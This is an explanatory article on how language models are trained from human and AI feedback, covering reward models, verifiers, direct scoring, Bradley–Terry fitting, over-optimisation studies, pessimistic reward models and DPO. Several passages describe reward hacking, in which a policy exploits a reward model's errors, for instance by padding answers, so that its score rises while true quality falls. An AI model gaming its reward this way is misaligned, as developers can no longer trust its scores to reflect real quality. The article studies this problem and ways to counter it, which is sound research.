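# Reward models, verifiers and direct scoring in reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback

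## How language models learn from feedback, and what can do the scoring

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model answers a prompt, people compare or criticise the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better kind of answer more likely. If another language model supplies the judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Both methods are used late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and has usually been trained on example answers to instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the figures for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the time ChatGPT came out: about 10,000 instruction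 examples, then comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

The optimisation algorithm needs a number for each answer, but feedback seldom comes in that form. A reader prefers one draft to another, a compiler prints an error message, or a user types a complaint. Methods for turning this feedback into a training signal range from a network trained on thousands of preferences to a procedure that tests theories about the task against each complaint. They differ in how much of the feedback they can use.

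### The setting and its terms

A *policy* gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) describes a language model as already being a policy, because it generates a response by sampling from such a distribution. An *action* is what the learner produces and is judged on. In most reinforcement learning, the learner takes many small actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Lambert points out that RLHF simplifies this considerably. The prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as a single action, and one reward covers all of it. Longer sequences of actions return when an agent calls a tool and then acts on its output.

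*Feedback* is whatever comes back after an action, such as a preference label, a critique, an error message or a correction. *Reward* is the number the learner should maximise. The two are the same in a video game that displays its score, but they can differ. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives only text as feedback. A function $r^*$ gives every action a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it.

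Such a learner can still do well or badly, and *regret* measures by how much it falls short. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{a} r^*(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[r^*(A_t)\big]\Big),$$

where $A_t$ is the action in round $t$, $\pi_t$ is the policy that chose it, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. Suppose the best possible summary of a story is worth 0.9 and the learner's three attempts are worth 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The regret is then 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. A learner that finds the best action and stays with it stops adding regret, while one that repeats a mistake pays for it every round. Because the rewards are hidden, only someone outside the process can do this sum. It is a yardstick for comparing methods, and the learner cannot train on it directly.

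### The training objective

What RLHF does train on is an average score minus a penalty for straying from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response sampled from the policy $\pi$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of that response. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$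 sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The penalty is there because $r$ only approximates the true reward $r^*$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a policy maximising only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

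How hard $\beta$ pulls is easiest to see from the policy that solves the objective exactly, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, writes as

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities add up to one. Take two summaries that the reference model finds equally likely, one with score 1 and the other with score 0. At $\beta=1$ the ideal policy picks the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ it picks that summary more than 99.99% of the time. If the scorer has ranked the two wrongly, the smaller $\beta$ makes the policy almost certain to write the worse one.

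Lambert describes how the first RLHF work on language models set a target divergence and used a controller to raise or lower $\beta$ to hit it. Later recipes settled on a small constant, and many recent ones have no penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model of that name, drops the penalty from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". While developing TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets $\beta$ to zero. Lambert says the penalty has become less common partly because much current training scores responses by checking them, and such scores are much less prone to over-optimisation than those from a learned reward model. The penalty is therefore best understood as protection against a faulty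 $r$, and how much of it a training run needs depends on where $r$ comes from.

The objective does not specify what does the scoring. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) gives two objectives, both without the penalty, whose scoring differs only in what is used as $r$. RLHF uses a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual method for mathematics and code, uses a verification function, for instance one that returns 1 if the answer equals the known solution and 0 otherwise. This second method also usually has the model write out its reasoning before the answer. Anything that returns a number for a response could be used as $r$.

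### One summary, five kinds of scoring

Suppose a prompt asks a model to summarise a short story in which a woman sells the family farm to pay for her brother's legal defence. The model's summary includes the sale and the trial but not her reason for selling. A reader replies that the summary is mostly accurate, but "it overlooks the main character's motivation". Xu and colleagues use this criticism to show how much more information a sentence can give than a score.

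A *reward model* is a network that has learned, usually from people's choices between pairs of responses, to give higher scores to the kinds of responses they prefer. It takes in only the prompt and the summary and outputs one number, so the reader's sentence can't affect the score at this point. The sentence could have had an influence earlier, if the reader had chosen a rival summary that explained the sale, but the label would have recorded only the choice.

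*Direct scoring* uses a rating from a general language model instead of a separate reward network. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) prompts the model as an expert summary rater to give a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), then uses that score as the reward in training. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model being trained as the judge, and rates each aspect of a summary in a separate query with its own rubric. In direct scoring too, the scorer sees the summary but not the reader's complaint, so it has to notice the missing motive unaided. Even if it does, the policy receives only a number.

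Scores from human raters lose information in the same way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave its raters a rubric that scores a summary 7 if it covers all the important information and 4 if it lacks at least one important piece. The farm summary would get a 4, and so would a summary that explained the motive but left out the trial, so the score doesn't show which information is missing.

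An *answer verifier* decides whether a response is correct or meets a stated criterion. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* gives a reward of 1 on programming tasks only if the program passes every test; a crash, a timeout or an incomplete answer earns 0. Summaries have no such tests, so someone would have to write a criterion, such as "explains why the main character sells the farm", before the verifier could fail a summary for not meeting it. A reader's complaint about the summary is a good source for that criterion, but the verifier does not turn complaints into criteria.

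The remaining two mechanisms do use the complaint as input. A function $g(a,o)$ scores the action $a$ together with the feedback $o$ it received. Working systems contain something close to this. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes an evaluator for AI agents that reads the user's request, the agent's output, a short record of the episode and the user's written feedback. It then grades how far the agent reached the goal, how well it worked and how satisfied the user seems. Thanks from the user count as +1.0 on satisfaction, and a neutral move to a new topic as +0.3. The judge in *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) also reads a response alongside the user's reply or the tool output that followed it. With one of its prompts, the judge decides whether the reply contains useful hindsight and, if it does, writes a hint of one to three sentences on how to improve the response, instead of giving a grade.

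A *constrained scorer* is such a function for which $g(a,o)$, averaged over the feedback that an action tends to draw, equals the reward of that action. If half of all readers would send complaints that score 0.4 and half would send praise that scores 0.8, the true reward of the summary must be 0.6. A grading prompt cannot guarantee this, so the evaluator in *From Memory to Skills* has the inputs and output of a constrained scorer but may not meet this condition.

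A *hypothesis verifier* takes a third input, a hypothesis $\eta$, which is a candidate description of the task from which the reward of every action can be worked out. The verifier returns a loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ that is zero when the hypothesis fits the feedback and positive when it conflicts. One hypothesis about the farm story might be that a good summary lists only the events. Another might be that a good summary also explains why the main character acts. The reader's complaint contradicts the first and fits the second. To score the summary, the learner must then work out what each hypothesis that fits the feedback implies about the reward. Xu and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as judge could do this by reading the text of the hypothesis.

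The table sets the five side by side, with invented scores for the farm summary.

| Mechanism | Takes in | Puts out | Farm summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and response | One number | −0.4, on a scale with no fixed zero |
| Direct scoring | Prompt, response and rating instructions | A rating | 6 out of 10 |
| Answer verifier | Response and a known answer, test or criterion | Usually pass or fail | Fails "explains why she sells the farm" |
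| Constrained scorer, $g(a,o)$ | Response and the feedback it drew | One number, equal to the reward on average | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis verifier, $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ | Response, feedback and a hypothesis about the task | A degree of conflict, with zero for none | 1 for "events only", 0 for "motives matter too" |

Developers combine these methods. For general conversation, *GLM-5* uses fixed rules, "outcome reward models" and "generative reward models" (language models that write out an evaluation). According to the paper, the rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, outcome reward models give steady scores but are easier for the policy to exploit, and generative reward models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

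### Two meanings of "verifier"

The word "verifier" referred to something that checks answers well before anyone applied it to hypotheses. As Lambert recounts, the 2021 paper behind GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, described "verifiers" trained to label a model's solution as correct or incorrect, by default making a prediction after every token. Much of the later literature also uses the word for something that checks a response, whether it is a trained network, a set of unit tests or a simple comparison with the known answer.

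Xu and colleagues' hypothesis verifier tests a belief about the task, using the response as part of the evidence. They distinguish it from both a reward model and a correctness oracle, and compare it to unit tests because it can show that a hypothesis conflicts with what the learner has observed but never that the hypothesis is true. The comparison is apt but can be confusing, because unit tests are also the standard answer verifier for code. In the farm example, an answer verifier with the motive criterion fails the summary. A hypothesis verifier can return zero on the same summary, which means only that the hypothesis agrees with the reader's complaint, not that the response is good.

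### Why not score the action and its feedback directly?

In Remark 2 of the June 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues discuss why a verifier loss is needed when a function could score the action and its feedback directly, a question that readers who know RLHF or RLAIF may well ask.

A direct scorer is much easier to use than a verifier because it outputs a number for each response, which is what the training objective requires. A verifier loss is useful only if the learner also has a set of hypotheses that includes the true one and a way to compute rewards from each hypothesis, both of which Xu and colleagues have to assume.

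The opposing argument is that a single written criticism can apply to many outputs. A score of 0.6 rates only the summary the reader saw, but the comment "It overlooks the main character's motivation" is relevant to every summary of the story the model might write next. A learner that keeps track of hypotheses can use the comment to lower its estimates for all summaries that leave the motivation out. The disagreement is over whether a learner with only scores can catch up, and how much regret it accumulates in the meantime.

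The learner in this theory chooses actions round after round, and in the experiments it is a language model whose weights stay fixed. RLHF and RLAIF change the model's weights, so a proof that the two mechanisms are equally good for the theory's learner would still leave open how they compare as training signals.

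## Training a reward model from human or AI preferences

A reward model supplies the $r(x,y)$ in the training objective by learning to predict which of two responses someone will prefer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual steps. Developers sample two responses to each of many prompts from a language model already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). An annotator picks the better response in each pair, and a network learns to predict those choices. The developers then freeze the network and use its score as the reward while reinforcement learning changes the policy.

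*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, trains its policy against a frozen public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. For this stage, it uses only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a length penalty discourages padding.

### Fitting scores to choices

An annotator's choice contains no score, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, writes each strength as $e^{r}$, which turns the rule into

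$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\theta$ the network's weights. The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

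$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Lambert notes that most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

Suppose a reader compares the summary of the farm story that omits the motive with one that explains it, and chooses the one that explains it. The network scores the chosen summary 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the network assigns the reader's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69\approx 0.37$. If the reader had chosen the other summary, the same scores would have produced a loss of about 1.17.

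The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$, here about −0.31, so the next training step widens the gap. At a gap of 3 the slope is only −0.05, but it never reaches zero, so training on this pair alone would widen the gap indefinitely. The rest of the data limits the gap, including similar pairs where other readers made the opposite choice.

### Labels from an AI judge

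RLAIF uses an AI model instead of a person to compare responses and keeps the other steps the same. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the researchers give a general language model the prompt, both responses and some instructions, then take the probabilities it assigns to answering "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses can sway the model, they ask it again with the order reversed and average the results. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second, whereas a single human choice amounts to 1 and 0.

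For a soft label $q$ on the first response, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the first response's score minus the second's. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta)-q$. With $q=0.6$ the slope is zero when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.6$, at a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 are therefore too far apart, and training pulls them together, although a hard label on the same pair would have pushed them further apart. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that hard labels record a preference of 0.51 and one of 0.99 identically, which makes the reward model's confidence less trustworthy.

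A reward model trained on soft labels learns to reproduce the judge's probabilities, so *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes the process as a form of model distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In the paper's main experiments, the judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the reward model started from the extra-small version. The smaller model can then score every response during training without the judge having to process instructions or generate reasoning. However, it learns the judge's mistakes along with its good judgements, and makes further mistakes where it imitates the judge poorly.

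Replacing human labels with AI labels made little difference on summarisation. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI labels to the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores. If the network added 5 to both summaries, they would score 6.2 and 5.4, and the gap, the probability and the loss would all be the same as before. Each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so every prompt can have its own constant:

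$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x).$$

The comparisons do carry information about scale. Doubling the original scores to 2.4 and 0.8 would raise the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83.

The free constant doesn't affect policy training. It shifts the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so the best response is still the best. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, it multiplies every response's weight by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and the normaliser $Z(x)$ cancels that factor. Regret doesn't change either, because it is a difference between rewards.

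The constant matters to anyone who reads a score on its own. If the farm summary scores −0.4 and a cake recipe scores 0.9, the recipe does not necessarily answer its prompt better than the summary answers its own. A rule that accepts any response scoring above zero would depend on an arbitrary offset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero before comparing one model with another. Comparisons alone also cannot produce a constrained scorer, because its average must equal the reward itself, without an unknown constant added.

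### The reward model goes stale

The reward model is trained on annotators' judgments of responses from the starting model. It stays fixed while reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it is soon scoring text unlike its training data.

Collecting more comparisons of the original kind does not solve this, and Ackermann and colleagues show why. A reward network generally cannot match human judgement on every possible response, so fitting it involves a compromise that favours the responses most common in the data. Write $\theta^\circ$ for the best weights on pairs from the starting policy and $\theta^*$ for the best weights on pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$. Unlimited data from the starting policy leads to $\theta^\circ$, but

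$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*),$$

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. Gao and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy goes on lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones, weighting each pair by how much more likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is than the starting policy $\pi_1$ to produce it:

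$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each of the two responses, the pair gets nine times the weight. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the method retrains it at intervals. It did better than standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. The method works best while the two policies overlap. Once the current policy writes mostly responses that the starting model almost never wrote, a few pairs with very large weights dominate the fit, and the error bound grows with the largest weight. Rating each response directly with a general language model, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tries, avoids the retraining.

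### Over-optimisation

Staleness is one cause of over-optimisation, in which the score rises but true quality does not. A reward model can also mislead on familiar text, because the highest-scoring of many similar responses is likely to be one it overrates. Gao and colleagues show that simple random error of this kind would slow the growth of true reward without reversing it. They did observe a reversal, which they attribute mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses.

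Their experiment is the classic measurement of the effect. Human labels were too expensive to trace a whole curve, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

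$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$. At twice that distance it is back to zero, so all the gain over the starting policy has gone. The researchers fitted this curve on $n$ up to 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

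Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. The gold score of a policy five times larger peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the gold score stopped rising sooner but was no higher at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. By their formula, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model for each, would add $\gamma d\log k$ to the final gold score if the coefficients stay constant. These results don't include the errors people make when they judge responses, because the gold model defines true quality here.

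Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. They treat the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of $N$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the data can't support a choice better than the best of those. A divergence of $K$ allows a selection about as strong as picking the best of $e^K$ responses. Whichever limit is lower sets the gain, so the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

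Tests of the part of the law about data used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, using all 300,000 comparisons would produce a gain only about 40% larger than using the first 600. The tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so it is still unknown whether the law holds when training changes the policy's weights.

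### What makes a reward model useful for training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy very slowly. Suppose the policy mostly writes two kinds of farm summary, and the reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51. The ranking is right, but the difference is too small to move the policy much. This reward model has low *reward variance*, which measures how widely its scores spread over the policy's own responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer.

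To test this, they took a high-quality reward model as the ground truth and made a copy that ranked everything identically but with much smaller gaps between scores. The copy's variance was 0.11, compared with 0.63 for a reward model trained on the policy's own responses, which ranked only 66% of such responses correctly. Over the training budget, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with less accurate reward models. Across all the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy had a negative correlation with that gain, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built for this test, so the negative correlation may not hold generally. Accuracy also matters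 more as training goes on, because policies trained on less accurate scores stop improving sooner and may get worse.

The choice of responses for the accuracy test also matters. Reward models trained a policy poorly, and tended to cause reward hacking, when they ranked stored responses well but the policy's own responses badly. *Rufus-Air* reports a similar problem. Of the datasets considered, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, but its prompts were broad and complex, and the reward model could not score the policy's new answers to them consistently. The final run used HH-RLHF prompts. Razin and colleagues also found that the best of four public reward models varied with the language model being trained, so a single leaderboard cannot show which reward model to use.

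Some scoring errors speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that often produces a mediocre response and rarely an excellent one. Each training step changes a response's probability in proportion to how likely the response already is. A plot-only summary worth 0.6 can therefore gain probability for a long time before a rare summary worth 0.9 becomes more likely. A reward model that wrongly gives the plot-only summary a low score prevents this delay. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes have little effect. The paper also introduces accuracy measures that weight each misranking by the harm it does. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

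Accuracy alone is also a weak guide to reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *R-Align* (2026), a measure that also checks the reasoning correlated at 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies on one benchmark. A reward model can evidently pick the right response for a bad reason, which then misleads the policy on other responses.

### Pessimistic reward models

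Another approach accepts that the reward model will make mistakes and lowers its score wherever it is uncertain. An ordinary Bradley–Terry network outputs one number with no measure of uncertainty, so a common method is to train several and see how far they disagree. Hahami and colleagues derive an adjusted score by imagining an adversary who shifts belief towards low rewards but pays a KL cost for doing so:

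$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]\ \approx\ \mu-\frac{v}{2\beta},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the scores and $v$ their variance. The approximation is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. As $\beta$ grows, the formula approaches the plain mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. It thus joins up three rules that researchers had already used: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance.

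Two invented summaries, each scored by five reward models, show how the rules differ:

| Summary | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, −0.8 | 0.80 | −0.8 | 0.40 |

The mean favours B, while the other two rules favour A because one reward model gave B a very low score. The approximation can also penalise a response too heavily. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives B a score of −3.2, far below the lowest of the five, whereas the exact formula gives −0.64. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. If all five reward models learned the same mistake from the same data, their scores will be similar and the penalty will not correct the mistake.

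Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect unfamiliar responses with a single reward model. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A response with a large prediction error is probably unusual, so they subtract the error from its score. They tested this on best-of-$n$ selection with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. With the plain reward model, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy with the penalized score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while selecting by familiarity alone held at 22.1%. The reward model's score made selection worse on these tasks, and the penalty only partly corrected for it.

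*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic for use in policy training. The method, PET, repeatedly picks the highest-scoring of 64 sampled responses and trains the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response. A second term in the loss keeps the reward model consistent with the original comparisons, so training can lower only the scores that those comparisons do not support.

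They then trained summarisation policies with one billion parameters, and a language-model judge compared the results with human-written summaries. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward model won 40.8% of comparisons, against 7.2% for the policy trained on the ordinary one. With the penalty, the ordinary reward model reached 40.2%. On this task, pessimism worked about as well as the penalty, and using both lowered the result to 36.0%. Pessimism had a larger advantage on a task that asked for positive film reviews, where PET scored 98.3% without the penalty and the ordinary reward model scored 91.8% with it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, scored 95.0%.

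## Training the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the policy writes no new responses during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists several later variants, most of which keep DPO's basic idea of getting the reward from the policy.

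### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by the normaliser $Z(x)$. The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term measures how much more likely the best policy is than the reference model to write the response. The second term is impractical to compute because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But this term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it is one of the constants $c(x)$ that comparisons cannot determine. It cancels when the reward of the rejected response $y_r$ is subtracted from that of the chosen response $y_c$.

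The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry rule and replace the unknown $\pi_\star$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$ in training. The loss for one comparison is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. DPO therefore minimises the same preference loss as reward modelling, but searches over policies instead of reward functions. If each candidate policy or reward function counts as a hypothesis, both methods minimise the same verifier loss.

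For the two farm summaries, suppose the reference model is three times as likely to write the plot-only summary as the one that explains the motive, and 69% of readers prefer the one with the motive. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.8. At $\beta=1$, the fitted policy multiplies the odds of the motive summary by $e^{0.8}\approx 2.2$, from 1:3 to about 0.74:1. At $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies them by $e^{8}\approx 2{,}981$, to about 994:1.

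### When the two routes give the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO can arrive at exactly the same policies. Its simplest theorem sets $\beta=1$ and rewards the policy for varied output instead of keeping it near a reference model. Every policy $\pi$ defines a reward function, $r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and the theorem assumes that the reward network can represent all of these functions and no others.

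Direct fitting and the first stage of RLHF minimize the same loss over the same set of functions. If direct fitting finds the policy $\hat\pi$, reward modelling therefore finds the reward $r=\log\hat\pi$. The second stage of RLHF then fits the policy closest to the distribution proportional to $\exp(r)$. Since $\exp(\log\hat\pi)=\hat\pi$, reinforcement learning returns the same policy as direct fitting.

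Both theorems assume that every optimisation reaches an exact optimum. The version with a reference model, which covers DPO, also requires that the policy network be able to represent the policies that would fit best if the network had no limits.

Both theorems hold even on a small or biased dataset, where the two routes produce the same errors. The stronger claim that both routes find the best policy under the true reward requires good data. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove the claim for unlimited comparisons, provided that the reward network can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the best policy. Under these conditions, the reward and policy function classes need not match.

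Real datasets usually contain one hard label for each pair, which causes problems for DPO because its loss depends only on the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the motive summary a probability of 0.02 and the plot-only summary 0.06. Training could lower these to 0.01 and 0.0001. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.45, even though the policy had become less likely to write the summary the reader chose. The lost probability would go to responses that nobody had compared. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) cites a proof by Fisch and colleagues that DPO may converge to a degenerate distribution.

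RLHF calculates its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it detects this kind of drift. The DPO loss has no such term. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the penalty holds only at DPO's optimal solution and does not constrain the policy before training reaches it. They also report a result by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every policy they might consider, while online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the best policy. Identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap, so a single label can no longer widen the gap without limit.

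### When the networks are too limited

A network may be too small or too restricted to represent the function it should learn. Shi and colleagues analyse each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge the final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward network represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
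| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may find a worse one |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may find a worse one |
| No | No | A tie if the two classes match; otherwise either method may win |

RLHF outperforms DPO when the policy network is too limited to represent the optimal policy, because RLHF chooses the available policy with the highest penalised reward. DPO instead chooses the one that best predicts people's choices between responses from the reference model, which can be a different policy.

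DPO can also run online, using new comparisons of responses from the current policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case with a limited policy network where this does not help, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO's objective close to that of RLHF. When the policy and reward networks are limited in the same way, however, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RLHF, because its comparisons follow the policy as it changes.

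They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better. The experiments show that the predicted reversals can occur in language models. But the researchers created each limitation on purpose, so the results do not show which one matters most in a large training run.

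### Why a policy can be harder to learn from limited data

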